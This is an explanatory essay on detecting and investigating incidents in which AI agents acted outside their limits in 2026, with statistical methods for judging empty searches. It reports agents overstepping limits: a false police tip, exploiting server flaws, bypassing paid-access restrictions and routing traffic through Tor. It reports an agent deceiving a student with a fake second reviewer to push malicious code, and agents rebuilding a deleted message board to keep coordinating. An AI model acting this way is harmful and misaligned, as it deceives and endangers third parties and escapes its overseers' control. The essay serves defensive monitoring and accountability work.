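On 18 July 2026 an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases, and the model filled in and submitted a form there.

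Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip was an invented eyewitness account, sent at about 11:30 at night. It entered the site's records, but the notification email went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, just over ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The police looked for the submission only after that, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

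The police therefore had the trace from the first night. A detective who had read it would probably have suspected a mistaken witness or a hoaxer, because people send false tips too and the form recorded nothing that obviously pointed to an AI model. The spam filter may have saved detectives time, but it also removed their only chance of noticing the tip.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic described the wider problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact. It notified each government agency involved but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request. Among outsiders, only the agencies can compare Anthropic's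 account with their server logs.

### The malicious code on GitHub

A week after the Philadelphia tip, agents in a British government test began to target real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given seven models internet access and a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the developers' cyberattack filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 came from the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

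In the most serious case, described in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a developer whose email address used a domain name that also appeared in records on the test machine. It wrongly concluded that the developer's projects were a way into the simulated network, then proposed adding malicious code to one of them.

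Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and warned the developer. The agent altered its proposal and argued with him. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the project who had reviewed the code and found it safe. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent planned to wait a few minutes before the second comment so that the support would look independent.

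The trick nearly worked. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and assessing it with Claude's help. This was much better evidence than either account's opinion, because the agent's arguments couldn't affect what the code did. The developer refused the change.

Demir had correctly worked out what was wrong, but he did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. AISI found that out separately, after its security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test machine through Tor. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

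Demir's warning probably came before that alert. The agent's denials, the changes to its code and the second account's comments all came between his warning and the shutdown, and would have been hard to fit into an hour. AISI says the alert came from general monitoring of its network and that it had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

### Who noticed first

| Incident | First to notice anything | Who recognised an AI agent's work |
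|---|---|---|
| Posts on the German wiki | A moderator, on 2 June, who took them for spam | Independent researchers in late August, though OpenAI staff may have done so earlier |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security systems | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July |
| Four intrusions during Anthropic's cyber tests | Anthropic, as far as is known | Anthropic, from its own records |
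| Malicious code on GitHub | Probably Demir | AISI, on 28 July |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Nobody, until Anthropic searched its logs | Anthropic, on 28 September |

In all five rows, computers outside the operator's control probably recorded something, but outsiders recognised an agent at work in only two. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes an especially clear example from the third row, in which Mythos 5 published a software package that ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic identified the incident when it reviewed its own test runs, and announced it nine days after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

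The table can't show what share of all incidents outsiders catch, because any incident that everyone missed would not be in it. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. IST points out that it is an AI company that defends itself with AI, and that an organisation with weaker defences might have suffered more damage.

Operators don't reliably observe their agents either. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different technical causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents.

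### What an empty search is worth

Investigators often look for an activity and find nothing. Suppose there are *k* hidden cases and the search has a chance *p* of finding each one. If the cases are independent, the chance that all of them escape is

$$P(\text{all escape}) = (1-p)^k$$

| Chance of finding each case | 1 hidden case | 5 hidden cases | 20 hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
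| 50% | 50% | 3% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | Practically zero |

A search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence against many hidden cases than against one. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the cases exist by the figure in the table. If an investigator thought there was a 50% chance that a single hidden case existed, and a search with a 50% chance of detecting it found nothing, the estimate would fall to 33%. If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the estimate would fall only to 47%.

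The formula fails if the cases tend to be missed together. If a company searches 80% of its records and finds 90% of the cases in them, *p* is 72% overall. For five independent cases, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.2%. But if one faulty system produced all five, and its records are either all searched or all left out, the chance is at least 20%.

In its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and on 30 July it reported three intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth intrusion among them, from January.

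Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity. The much wider coverage makes the second result more convincing, and the scan caught every known case. But a scan that finds only half of such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and the known cases may be easier to find than the rest. The result also wasn't meant to rule out less severe incidents, and Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 19 days after publishing the result.

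Coverage also limits what can be concluded from another of Anthropic's results. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes and found none where the test ran inside its own containment software. This is useful evidence about the software, but it has little bearing on tests built by an outside partner, and all four known intrusions happened in such tests.

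The same problem arose in Iraq. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. But *p* was close to zero for the plants it hadn't declared.

Few searchers publish a value for *p*, but they can measure it. Someone else plants known examples among the records, and the searchers count how many they find. If they find 18 of 20, *p* is probably high for cases that resemble the planted ones. It could be much lower for unfamiliar cases. For example, analysts who were good at spotting centrifuge purchases missed the calutrons.

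### Estimating what remains unfound

When two teams have searched separately, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how much both have missed. If the first team found *n*<sub>1</sub> sites, the second found *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

In an invented example, one team finds 18 websites that agents have used and another finds 12, with 6 on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's sites. If it also found half of all such sites, there are 36 in total. The teams found 24 different sites between them, so about 12 remain unfound.

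The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Chance could easily have made the overlap 4 or 8 instead of 6, which would have changed the estimate to 54 or 27. The teams also need to agree on what counts as one site. A site that one team wrongly attributed to agents is unlikely to be on the other team's list, so such mistakes inflate the estimate.

A more serious problem arises when both teams start from the same clues. Suppose there are 60 sites, and only 20 of them contain phrases from a published report. Both teams search for those phrases, and the first finds 18 of the 20 while the second finds 12, with about 11 on both lists. The formula gives about 20 and misses the other 40, because it estimates only the number of sites that the teams' method could have found.

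Most of the volunteers who extended the wiki search also started from shared clues, so an estimate of the total based on their overlap would probably be too low. Comparing teams that use different evidence would be better, for example one that searches for text and one that examines server logs. Teams that deliberately divide the work overlap less than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too high.

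### What changes after a method is published

Showing India the evidence in 1995 helped prevent a test that year, but it also revealed what the satellites could detect. Pabian writes that by 1990 researchers expected public satellite imagery to lead governments, and even companies, to use camouflage and deception. He also quotes a CIA journal article that attributes significant gaps in Western knowledge of the Soviet nuclear programme to Soviet deception and a lack of reliable sources on the ground.

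An empty search is therefore weaker evidence after the method becomes public, because *p* has probably fallen for any actor who has read about it. It hasn't fallen for old traces that the actor can't change, such as the agents' old posts that were still on other sites after the wiki report came out. Investigators lose less by publishing if they save the existing evidence first.

Investigators could keep part of a method secret, as Cloudflare did in the Perplexity case. That may keep the method working for longer, but outsiders can't check its false-alarm rate. A reasonable compromise is to show the full method to independent reviewers and publish its measured error rates.

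AI agents can adapt without reading about any method. In August, OpenAI researchers described deleting a message board agents were using inside the company's network, Scientific American reported. The agents set up another by a different route and resumed working together. Developers can also change a model's behaviour by training it, as Anthropic says it is doing after the October cases. If the training corrects only the behaviour that monitors catch, a later fall in detected incidents could mean the remaining ones are harder to detect.

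### Where agents differ from states

A missile silo takes months to build, so a satellite that misses it one day can photograph it the next. Mythos 5's software package was online for about an hour, so an investigator who checked once a day at a random time would have had about a 4% chance of seeing it. Automatic records such as server logs are therefore much more useful than occasional inspections for detecting what agents do.

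An operator can easily make thousands of copies of an agent, but the more copies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will go unnoticed. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had an independent 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that none would be noticed was less than 0.1%. However, copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a method that misses one may miss them all. This similarity also makes a confirmed case a good reason to check other agents with the same model and task.

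Agents usually run on rented machines, so the images of buildings and records of purchases that expose state programmes seldom lead to them.

Agents are easier to investigate in that they often leave text that outsiders can read, whereas the builders of the Chinese silos left no public notes about how many missiles they expected. But the text may be false. The agent on GitHub denied what its code did and invented a reviewer to support the denial. Even with the agent's written reasoning, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

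### A checklist for judging a report

1. **Separate the claims.** Does the evidence show that something happened, what it was, who did it and why, or only some of these?
2. **Look for an ordinary explanation.** How often would the same trace appear without the activity, as with tubes for rockets? Did any specialist disagree?
3. **Change the base rate.** Would the conclusion survive if the activity were ten times rarer than the investigators assume?
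4. **Count origins instead of reports.** Could one person, one agent or one list of addresses be behind several of the sources?
5. **Check numbers at their source.** IST attributes 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, but AISI's own count is 17 of 19.
6. **Ask what a faker would have needed.** Could an impostor have left the same traces?
7. **If the search was empty, ask for *p*.** Which records did it cover, and has anyone tested it on known cases?
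8. **Find out who could settle the question.** Have the investigators asked the operator, the hosting company and the affected site for their records?
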